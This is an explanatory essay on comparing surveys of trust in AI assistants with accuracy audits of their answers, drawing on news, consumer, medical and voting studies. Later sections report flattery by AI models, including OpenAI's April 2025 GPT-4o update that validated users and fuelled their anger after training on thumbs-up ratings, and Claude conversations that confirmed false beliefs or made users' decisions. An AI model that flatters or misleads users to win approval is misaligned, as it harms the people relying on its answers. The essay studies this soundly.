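The EBU audit grew out of an earlier BBC study, which found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers collected in December 2024. To measure change since then, the EBU compares that figure with the BBC's own results in the later audit, where 37% of 237 answers had significant issues. It doesn't use the audit's overall figure of 45%, because journalists from 22 broadcasters made those judgments. The 14-point drop has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real.

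The size of the improvement is harder to determine. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. If the free versions were weaker, the assistants improved by more than 14 points. But the second round probably had fewer questions about breaking news, which would have made that round easier.

Accuracy improved less clearly than the overall results. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemini's share fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, showed no improvement.

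### Forty questions, then fifteen

Which? ran its first test in September 2025, using 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers on accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, for example whether they warned people to see a doctor. In 2026, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Each answer could earn up to 20 marks on each of five criteria, which now included honesty, for a maximum of 100.

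| Tool | 2025, 40 questions | 2026, 15 money questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

These scores combine five criteria, including accuracy, so they aren't percentages of correct answers. Perplexity's 60% in 2026 combines 58% for accuracy with 69% for honesty and 47% for ethical responsibility. Without the ethical responsibility criterion, Perplexity would have scored 63% and ChatGPT 62%. The 2025 score for AI Overviews is based on only 28 questions, because Google didn't show an overview for the other 12. Which? adjusted the score in proportion, but that works only if the missing questions were about as hard as the rest.

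#### Google's objection

Google complained that 15 queries were "not a representative sample size", which is a fair criticism of the scores. If each answer were simply right or wrong, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For ChatGPT's 64% on 40 questions, the margin is 15 points either way. For 60% on 15 questions, it is 25 points, so the true score could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

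The real margins are smaller because answers could earn partial marks. If the marks for the 15 questions had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 15 points, the margin would be about 8 points. Gemini's two-point lead over Copilot could still easily be due to chance, and its eight-point lead over ChatGPT would be uncertain. Which? could help readers judge the margins by publishing every mark. Because all the tools answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would also be more precise than comparing averages.

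But the objection doesn't affect the individual errors that Which? found. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Someone who acted on one of these answers could lose money, however many other questions the tools got right.

An audit needs about 370 right-or-wrong questions to measure a score of 60% with a margin of error of 5 points. Collecting more answers to the same questions reduces the margin less than adding new questions. The EBU's 2,709 answers to the shared questions suggest a margin of under 2 points, but they cover only 30 questions, which varied greatly in difficulty. Judging from the easiest and hardest questions the EBU lists, the margin for news questions in general is about 4 points, even if the 30 were selected at random.

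### Results from late 2026

The newest figures come from October 2026, when the Dewey Square Group tested seven AI tools on voters' questions on behalf of the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR the day before the US midterm elections, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and in 5.9% of answers the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

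About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings.

Assistants have improved since 2025, but comparing 13.9% with the EBU's 20% can't show by how much. Only four of the seven tools were in both studies, and questions about voting rules are easier to mark than questions about Trump's tariffs because they have definite answers.

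Full Fact published its first results in 2026, after its staff marked models' answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But several models presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied to the whole UK.

### Questions from real people

In all of these audits, the auditor writes the question and an expert reads the answer. Real users have to decide what to mention and then what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in a study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

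Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got up to two scenarios each. Some could ask one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), and a comparison group could use whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or health websites. The experiment ran from August to October 2024.

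Bean and colleagues also tested the models alone, giving each one the whole scenario. In a third test, one model played the patient and asked another for help.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

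People who used the models chose the right level of care no more often than the comparison group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. If auditors had typed in the complete scenarios, the models would have scored nearly perfectly on naming conditions.

The transcripts show where information got lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out something the model needed, and the person added more later in only seven of these. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. At most about half of the people who got such a suggestion can have included it in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of which were correct, and people struggled to pick the right ones.

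Small differences in wording also changed the models' answers substantially. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct, and people named only 1.33 on average. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might have described it more fully or taken the advice more seriously.

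#### What has been found since

All three models are now more than two years old, and newer ones score higher on medical tests. Bean and colleagues expected this but were unsure whether real users would benefit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests still start from a tidy description of the case and so skip the stage where a patient tries to put a vague worry into words. The paper proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

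Newer products have also done badly when tested without human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way the test asked its questions also affected the failure rate. The wording of a question can therefore bias an audit as well as a survey.

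People don't always miss so much of the information an assistant could give them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web themselves. Political facts may be easier to get from a chatbot because the user only has to ask about a topic and read the answer, whereas a patient has to know which symptoms matter.

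Auditors can imitate part of this difficulty by asking incomplete questions. In its 2026 test, Which? asked each tool how much a user could borrow for a mortgage, but left out details the answer depends on. If a tool asked for them, the researchers said the user earned £35,000 and had saved £10,000 for a deposit. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first asked only about salary.

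## Setting survey results beside audit results

News reports about audits often also mention a survey on trust. Together, the results suggest that AI assistants are misleading their users, because many people trust them and they make many errors. When Which? published its September 2025 test, it warned of a "worrying mismatch between consumer trust in AI and the standard of responses". The BBC and the EBU made the same argument in the foreword to their news audit, setting its error rates beside a BBC finding that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. They called this "misplaced confidence". Ponsford (2025) relayed their conclusion to the news industry in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*.

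Marta, who claimed $600 too much on her tax return, fits the argument because she expected a right answer, got a wrong one and used it without checking. The argument works only if many users are like her in all three ways. A trust percentage and an error rate can't establish that, because people who trust an assistant may expect some errors, ask mostly about things it gets right, or check its answers.

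### Whether users expect too much

About 71% of ChatGPT's users in the Which? survey trusted it a fair amount or a lot, and ChatGPT scored 64 out of 100 in the test. These numbers can't be compared directly because the first is a share of users and the second is a test score. If all 100 users in a survey expected 64% of ChatGPT's answers to be right and called that "a fair amount" of trust, the survey would show 100% trust, although nobody expected too much. If 30 users thought ChatGPT was never wrong and the other 70 distrusted it, the survey would show only 30% trust, although those 30 would be badly mistaken.

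The BBC's figure supports the argument better because it measures complete trust. Judges found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the news answers, so anyone who completely trusts such answers expects too much. But only about a third of adults reported complete trust, and the survey asked about summaries of information in general, not news answers.

People can also trust an assistant without thinking it especially reliable. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a Reuters Institute survey in nine countries. Of the people who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. Only 21% said they used AI because its information was more reliable than other sources, while 64% said they used it because it gave a faster, easier answer.

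The comparison also depends on which survey is used. Simon reports that 72% of people who use AI for news trust its answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* puts the share at 44%, citing the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Beside the same audit results, users look credulous at 72% and wary at 44%.

Pollsters could ask users for an estimate that auditors can check, such as "Out of ten answers about tax, how many would you expect to be right?" If users said nine and auditors found six, the gap would measure overtrust directly.

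### Comparing tool by tool

If people trusted assistants regardless of quality, they would trust good and bad tools equally. Which? has trust figures and test scores for four tools, both from September 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) can also be compared with the EBU's results, because YouGov ran its survey in six countries in June and July 2025, just after the EBU's broadcasters had collected the assistants' answers.

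| Tool | Users who trust it (Which?) | Test score (Which?) | Adults who trust it minus adults who distrust it (Reuters Institute) | News answers with no significant issue (EBU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70–72% | 64 | +12 | 64% |
| Gemini | 70–72% | 69 | +7 | 24% |
| Copilot | 70–72% | 68 | +5 | 63% |
| Meta AI | 60% | 55 | −4 | not tested |

In the Which? data, Meta AI had the worst score and was the least trusted, while users trusted the other three tools about equally. The correlation between trust and score is high, about 0.9, but it comes almost entirely from Meta AI. Even if trust had nothing to do with quality, the least trusted of four tools would have a one-in-four chance of being the worst.

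Meta AI's users may also distrust it for reasons other than accuracy, such as their opinion of Meta. Which? found that Gemini's users were just as likely to have come across their assistant in an app without choosing it, but they trusted it much more, so this doesn't explain the difference in trust.

This comparison weakens the idea that users pay no attention to quality. It doesn't refute the mismatch claim, because users can rank four tools correctly and still expect too much of all of them. Which? also pointed out that some of the most popular tools were among the least reliable, and ChatGPT came second to last. But that point is about popularity, and although ChatGPT had twice as many users as Gemini, the share who trusted it was about the same.

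In the other pair of columns, Gemini ranks second for trust and has significant issues far more often than the other assistants. Most of those issues were missing or faulty sources. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants the EBU tested, so if users care mainly about facts, they had hardly any difference to notice.

The Reuters Institute's figures cover all adults, including those who have never used the tool. In the UK, more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. Two months later, about 71% of its UK users trusted it. The two results are compatible, but the first makes it harder to describe the British public as too trusting.

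### People, answers and questions

Audits count answers, and heavy users receive a large share of them, but a survey counts each heavy user only once. In the Which? survey, 64% of frequent users trusted AI search, against 31% of the rest and 47% overall. Frequent users were almost half of the group. If they asked ten times as many questions as the others, about 61% of answers would go to someone who trusted AI search, which strengthens the mismatch argument because that share is higher than the 47% in the survey.

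But frequent users also check more. Which? found that 36% of them often or always compare one AI tool's results with another's, against 11% of less frequent users. How much this helps depends on whether the tools make the same error. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes two errors from the Which? test. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the planted mistake about the ISA allowance, but Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, so a second opinion would probably have helped. On cancelled and delayed flights, all the tools suggested that passengers get compensation only if the airline is at fault, so asking another tool would only have made a passenger more confident in the wrong answer.

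Users can also check an answer by following its links. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports an Ipsos study for the publishers' trade body AOP, in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. Publishers want those clicks, but people who don't click aren't necessarily careless, since someone asking for a capital city has no need to. Trust doesn't always discourage clicking, either. Among people who saw AI answers in search results, the Reuters Institute found that 46% of those who trusted the answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them.

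The surveys and audits also cover different uses of AI. The EBU tested assistants on news questions, but in Simon's survey only 9% of people had used AI for news in the past week, while 38% had used it to get information. In the Which? survey, 32% of AI search users used it to help draft text such as emails and CVs. A respondent thinking of a well-written email can reasonably report high trust in a tool that gives poor legal advice.

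Dates and versions matter because products change quickly. Which? ran its survey and its test in the same month, but a July 2026 Advanced Television article set that year's survey figures, including the 10% who use chatbots for news, beside the EBU's year-old 45% figure.

An error rate can fall sharply in less time than that. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes tests that the AI start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times on 4,326 Google searches. Google's AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to a newer model. Errors fell by two-fifths in four months. But in February the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% in October, so even users who clicked the links would often have been unable to confirm a right answer. Only about 40% of all February answers were both correct and fully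 supported.

Errors also differ in severity. One mistake in the Times analysis was the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, given as 1987 instead of 1986. In an error rate, this counts the same as advice that leads someone to break the tax rules.

### Satisfying answers that are wrong

Even if a survey and an audit covered exactly the same answers, and found that 77% satisfied the user and 70% were correct, the two percentages wouldn't show how many users had been misled. The answers that matter most are the wrong ones that satisfy the user, like Marta's.

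At most 70 of every 100 answers can be both satisfying and correct, because only 70 are correct. The other seven satisfying answers must be wrong, so the share can't be below 7%. It can't be above 30% either, because only 30 answers are wrong. Both limits are possible:

| Of 100 answers | All the unsatisfying answers are wrong | All the unsatisfying answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and satisfying | 70 | 47 |
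| Correct but unsatisfying | 0 | 23 |
| Wrong but satisfying | 7 | 30 |
| Wrong and unsatisfying | 23 | 0 |

In the first case, users are unhappy with 23 of the 30 wrong answers, so their ratings are a good guide to errors. In the second, they are happy with every wrong answer and complain only about correct ones. If satisfaction were unrelated to accuracy, users would be unhappy with 23% of the wrong answers.

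If a share *s* of answers satisfy users and a share *c* are correct, the share that are both satisfying and wrong is at least *s* − *c* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *s* and 1 − *c*. For a popular assistant, the upper limit is usually 1 − *c*, which depends only on the audit. If 91% of answers are correct, at most 9% can be both satisfying and wrong. The possible range narrows as assistants improve.

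These limits apply only if both percentages describe the same answers. For ChatGPT, 71% is the share of users who trust it, and 64 is an average mark that includes clarity and usefulness, so the 7-point difference does not show that it misleads at least 7% of users.

### Weighting an audit by use

Auditors usually give every question equal weight, but users don't ask about every subject equally often. Suppose an assistant scores 90 on everyday facts, 70 on travel and 50 on tax, an average of 70. If 70% of real questions are about everyday facts, 20% about travel and 10% about tax, the weighted average is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 82. If the shares for facts and tax were reversed, it would be 58.

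Weighting can also change which tool scores higher. In the 2025 Which? test, AI Overviews scored 70 overall and Gemini 69. Laughlin reports that AI Overviews did better on law and on health and diet, while Gemini did better on money and on consumer rights and travel. Someone who mostly asks about money may therefore be better off with Gemini, despite its lower total.

The weights can come from a survey or from logs. Which? found that 35% of AI search users used it to research health or wellbeing, but that share of people is a poor guide to how many questions they asked. People also misremember what they use assistants for. If users of the invented assistant recalled their questions as 50% facts, 30% travel and 20% tax, the weighted score would be 76 instead of 82. Logs would show the actual mix, but only the companies have them.

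Google objected that the Times analysis didn't reflect what people search for. Google could publish the share of searches on each subject, which would let auditors weight their results accordingly. Without such data, error counts for the whole service are guesses. Search Engine Land combined the 9% error rate with Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and suggested that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as the test questions. In the Which? test, only 28 of 40 questions produced an AI Overview.

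Weighting by use can also hide the most important problem. Suppose the scores for facts, travel and tax are percentages of correct answers. In every 100 questions, the assistant then makes seven errors about facts, six about travel and five about tax. If these errors cost the user $1, $5 and $150 each, they cost $787 in total, $750 of it from tax. The score of 82 is a fair measure of typical use, but tax, a tenth of the questions, causes 95% of the losses. Auditors should therefore publish scores by subject as well as a total.

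### The case for pairing them anyway

Consumer groups have good reasons to publish surveys and audits together. To justify a warning, they need evidence that some errors are costly and easy to miss, and that many people could encounter them, but they don't need to estimate how many people an assistant has misled. Which? has evidence of both. About 17% of AI search users say they often or always use these tools instead of consulting a financial professional. Which? estimates that more than 25 million UK adults search with AI, so 17% is at least 4 million people. If one in a hundred of them acted on a costly mistake in a year, that would be more than 40,000 people.

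A study that recorded people's questions, their reactions and the right answers would be better evidence, but it would take months, and the companies might have replaced the models before it came out. The companies hardly dispute the advice to check answers. Google said it builds in reminders to double-check information, and Microsoft said it encourages people to verify what Copilot tells them.

Comparing survey and audit results also helps researchers decide what to study next. For example, if more people replace a professional with AI for health questions than for legal ones, but errors are much more common in legal answers, an auditor can multiply reliance by error rate for each subject and compare the results.

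The weakness is that the warnings tend to be too broad. The EBU's press release for the news audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), makes the same overstated 45% claim in its title as DW did. In it, the EBU's Jean Philip De Tender worries that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". Exaggerated warnings about assistants could have the same effect. If they lower trust equally in subjects where an assistant is 90% accurate and subjects where it is 50% accurate, people will reject more good answers, and their trust will be no better calibrated.

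Specific warnings avoid much of this. Laughlin's article lists five bad answers and explains what was wrong with each. Readers learn to check the ISA allowance and to question what an assistant says about flight compensation, which is more useful than knowing that ChatGPT scored 64.

### What each method catches

Users notice things that accuracy audits leave out. In interviews for CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization*, chatbot users described the tools as fast, easy, friendly and personalised. Neither the EBU audit nor the Which? audit had a criterion for speed. The interviewees also moved between chatbots, news sites, search engines and official sources, whereas auditors judge each answer as if the user would read nothing else.

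Tone is another example. When two broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it wrongly denied that they had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. The journalists could mark the answer as inaccurate, and they commented that Gemini was blaming the user, but the EBU's scheme had no mark for a patronising tone. A survey question about whether the assistant treats people with respect would pick this up.

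Refusals can distort an audit's results. The EBU left refusals out of its marking, which made little difference because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Leaving them out could matter a lot for a more cautious assistant. Suppose an assistant gets 8 of 80 easy questions wrong and would get 10 of 20 hard ones wrong. Its error rate is 10% if it refuses all the hard questions and 18% if it answers them. Refusing gives it a better audit result, but its users lose ten correct answers and would probably say so in a survey.

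Users may not realise that an answer doesn't apply to them. In its 2026 test, Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without mentioning that the person was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini described a look-back period of 60 to 180 days, although UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A British traveller might be pleased with that answer, fail to declare a condition from last year, and discover the mistake only when the insurer refuses to pay.

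Some errors would show up only in an audit. A passenger who believes an assistant's wrong advice about flight compensation may decide not to claim, and would probably tell a pollster that the answer was quick, clear and helpful.

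## Whether satisfaction follows accuracy when both are measured on the same answers

Survey ratings can't be matched to an auditor's marks, so comparing them doesn't reveal how often people are satisfied with wrong answers. A few researchers have instead collected a satisfaction rating and an accuracy check on the same answer. In most of their experiments, people rated good answers only slightly higher than bad ones. When the bad answers were flattering, people preferred them.

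### Rating an answer before and after learning the truth

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 study of 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each saw a picture of a phone showing one question and a chatbot's reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a short physics calculation, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The researchers wrote a correct and a wrong reply to each question, so the results don't depend on any particular model, and assigned participants to replies at random. The wrong replies said to water the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and gave a starting dose of labetalol of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

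On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct replies 3.78 on average and wrong replies 3.63. The gap in how much they would trust the chatbot's responses was even smaller, at 0.08 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone who saw a correct reply would have reported more trust than someone who saw a wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

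The researchers then told everyone whether the reply was right and asked about trust again. The gap grew to 1.94 standard deviations, which means that a person who got a correct reply reported more trust than a person who got an incorrect one about 91% of the time. Participants evidently cared a great deal about accuracy but couldn't judge it from the reply alone.

About four in five participants also saw a cue such as "high confidence" or "low confidence" beside the reply. The researchers assigned these cues at random, regardless of whether the reply was right. People rated the accuracy of replies with a high-confidence cue 3.77 on average and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62, almost exactly the same difference as between correct and wrong replies. They also rated medical replies as less accurate than the other two kinds, whether or not they were right. This caution is sensible, but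 it doesn't help people tell which medical replies are wrong.

People are probably better at spotting errors in daily life than they were in the experiment, where participants hadn't asked the question themselves, had no use for the answer, and saw only one reply. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by the same team, nearly 95% said they check AI answers at least some of the time. But 79% said they were at least moderately confident that they could evaluate an answer's accuracy, and the experiment gives little support for that confidence.

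Ratings depend heavily on how obvious the errors are. In Scharowski and colleagues' videos, the bad chatbot made glaring mistakes, and its trust score was lower than the good chatbot's by 43% of the scale's length. Warren and colleagues' correct and wrong replies differed in perceived accuracy by only 4%.

### Medical answers that doctors had marked

In an older experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than the models in current assistants. Four physicians marked each answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

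They then put together 30 highly accurate AI answers, 30 less accurate ones and 30 written by HealthTap's doctors. Each of 96 members of the public rated ten of these answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

| Rating | Highly accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
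| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Readers rated the highly accurate AI answers above the less accurate ones on every measure, so they did tell the two apart to some degree. They were more likely to reject a less accurate answer (13% against 5%), but they still accepted the great majority of the less accurate answers.

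Some of that acceptance may have been reasonable. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" went into the less accurate group, and a reader who called it valid wasn't clearly mistaken. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues later had three of them score answers written by doctors too, those three scored the AI's answers lower, but six other physicians who didn't know the source scored the two kinds about equally. So the 44% may be too high, and some of the "less accurate" answers may have been fine.

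The bottom row of the table suggests that readers were responding to how clear the answers were. They found the doctors' answers, which were often terse, the hardest to understand, and rated them lowest on everything else too. Clear writing helps readers, but wrong answers can be just as clear as correct ones.

Professionals also respond to the manner of an answer. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to real questions from an online counselling forum. The answers came from therapists, ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups found the AI answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists' answers. The researchers did not collect judgments of whether the answers were correct, so the agreement between the two groups is not evidence that they were accurate.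 Liking the answers didn't make people trust the source either, since 74% said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support.

### Flattering answers

Advice about personal conflicts can seldom be checked against a correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used crowd judgments instead in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose four conflicts in which readers blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o took the poster's side.

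In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the author and read either a reply that endorsed what they had done or one that agreed with the crowd. Those who read the endorsing reply rated its quality higher, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.9 in the other, although the crowd would have called that reply wrong. They also trusted its source more and were more likely to want to use that source again.

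In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter or to disagree. People again rated the flattering chatbot higher, by about half a point. Those who had been flattered came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

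There are good reasons to doubt that these results are evidence about accuracy. A Reddit vote reflects the norms of the people who vote there. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, so the flattering chatbot may sometimes have been right. The experiments had no neutral reply, and people might mark down any reply that tells them they behaved badly. Even so, marking down such replies would distort satisfaction scores for an assistant that gives honest advice.

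People who knew that an AI had written a reply trusted it less than people who thought a human had, but they were no less swayed by it. Their stated trust was therefore a poor measure of how much the reply influenced them. Participants also often called flattering chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a survey that asks whether an assistant is honest could give flattering assistants higher scores.

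The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may flatter less. But the finding about which replies people like doesn't depend on the model, because the researchers controlled whether the replies were flattering.

### Thumbs-up ratings for harmful conversations

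In the largest comparison of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The conversations took place from late 2024 to late 2025, and in each one the user had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The model Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each conversation for three ways the assistant could mislead users or take over their decisions: confirming a false belief, such as a persecution theory; making moral judgments that users should have reached alone; and making personal decisions for them, such as writing every message to a partner.

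Conversations that the model flagged for any of these risks had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects. If users had noticed the risk and disliked it, the flagged conversations should have been rated lower.

The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation better than average, while users who had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values rated it far worse. The signs of that second harm often include regret. For example, some users sent a message that the assistant had written, then returned to say that they should have listened to their own intuition. So users can tell good advice from bad once they see its results. People who have come to believe in a conspiracy have had no such correction,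 and they continue to give positive ratings.

A model labeled the conversations in this comparison, and its labels concern harm rather than factual accuracy. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". But they flagged conversations at "moderate" or above, so the model could confuse "mild" with "moderate" in many conversations and still meet this standard. Users also gave each conversation a single rating, which may reflect a pleasant answer before or after the harmful one.

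These conversations are rare and would barely affect an overall satisfaction score, so a company would have to look for them specifically. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had a severe risk of confirming a false belief.

### When ratings become a training target

Companies use ratings to train assistants as well as to evaluate them. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to give answers that earn a higher score, called a reward. The score often comes from a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answer they would like better. If people tend to like flattery, the preference model can learn to score it highly, and the further training then makes flattery more common, although nobody asked for it.

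OpenAI came to this conclusion about its own product after updating GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

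Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the fuller explanation that followed. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Adding a sensible extra signal can make training favour flattery, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 on the main signal and 5 from users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 8. With the main signal alone, training favours the candid answer. With equal weight on both signals, the candid answer averages 6.5 and the flattering one 7, so training favours the flattering answer.

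OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the new model was slightly "off", but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI's other evaluations missed it. The company also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare their reactions. Users liked the update, which persuaded OpenAI to launch it. A/B tests are a sound way to find out which version people prefer, but these measured much the same thing that training had just increased, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers were better.

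Ratings don't inevitably lead to flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to draw out the kinds of harm described above, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to choose the best answer. Its choices were harmful about as often as answers picked without it. Unlike users' thumbs-up ratings, the preference model didn't favour harmful answers, but it hadn't learned to avoid them either.

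Once a company trains on thumbs-up ratings, a rise in the share of answers rated thumbs-up is weak evidence that its answers are improving. The company also needs a measurement that it doesn't use in training.

### A rating and an expert mark for every answer

That second measurement could be a study of an assistant in everyday use. The company would draw conversations at random, ask those users to rate one answer, and have experts mark the same answers for accuracy. The random draw matters because few people press the thumbs buttons unprompted, and those who do may be unusual. The study is technically feasible, since OpenAI's pop-up survey already linked users' replies to their conversations.

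The experts should see the whole conversation so they can tell whether the assistant missed something the user mentioned. They shouldn't see the user's rating. Ideally, they also wouldn't know which answers came from AI, because Shekar and colleagues' physicians marked more harshly when they knew. Users should rate the answer before learning the verdict, because Warren and colleagues' participants changed their ratings so much after learning it.

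Suppose the company collects ratings and marks for 500 answers.

| | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Wrong | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

Of the 500 answers, 385 (77%) are satisfying and 350 (70%) are accurate. Based on those totals alone, anywhere from 7% to 30% of the answers could be both wrong and satisfying. The table shows that 105 answers (21%) are.

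Two rates measure how well the ratings follow accuracy. The rate of misplaced satisfaction is the share of wrong answers that satisfied the user (105 of 150, or 70%). The rate of misplaced doubt is the share of correct answers that didn't satisfy the user (70 of 350, or 20%). Both rates would be zero if users could always recognise a good answer.

"Misplaced" describes the mismatch and does not imply that the user is at fault. Marta, whose wrong tax answer would be one of the 105, had no way of seeing the error. Many of the 70 people who were unhappy with a correct answer may have had good reason, for example because it was too long or came with a lecture.

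#### How much a satisfied user tells you

Before users rate an answer, the odds that it is correct are 350 to 150, or 2.33 to 1. Users are satisfied with 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so a satisfied rating multiplies the odds by 80/70, or 1.14. The odds become 2.67 to 1, which raises the chance that the answer is correct from 70% to 73%. A dissatisfied rating multiplies the odds by 20/30 and lowers the chance to 61%, so most of the answers that dissatisfy users are still correct.

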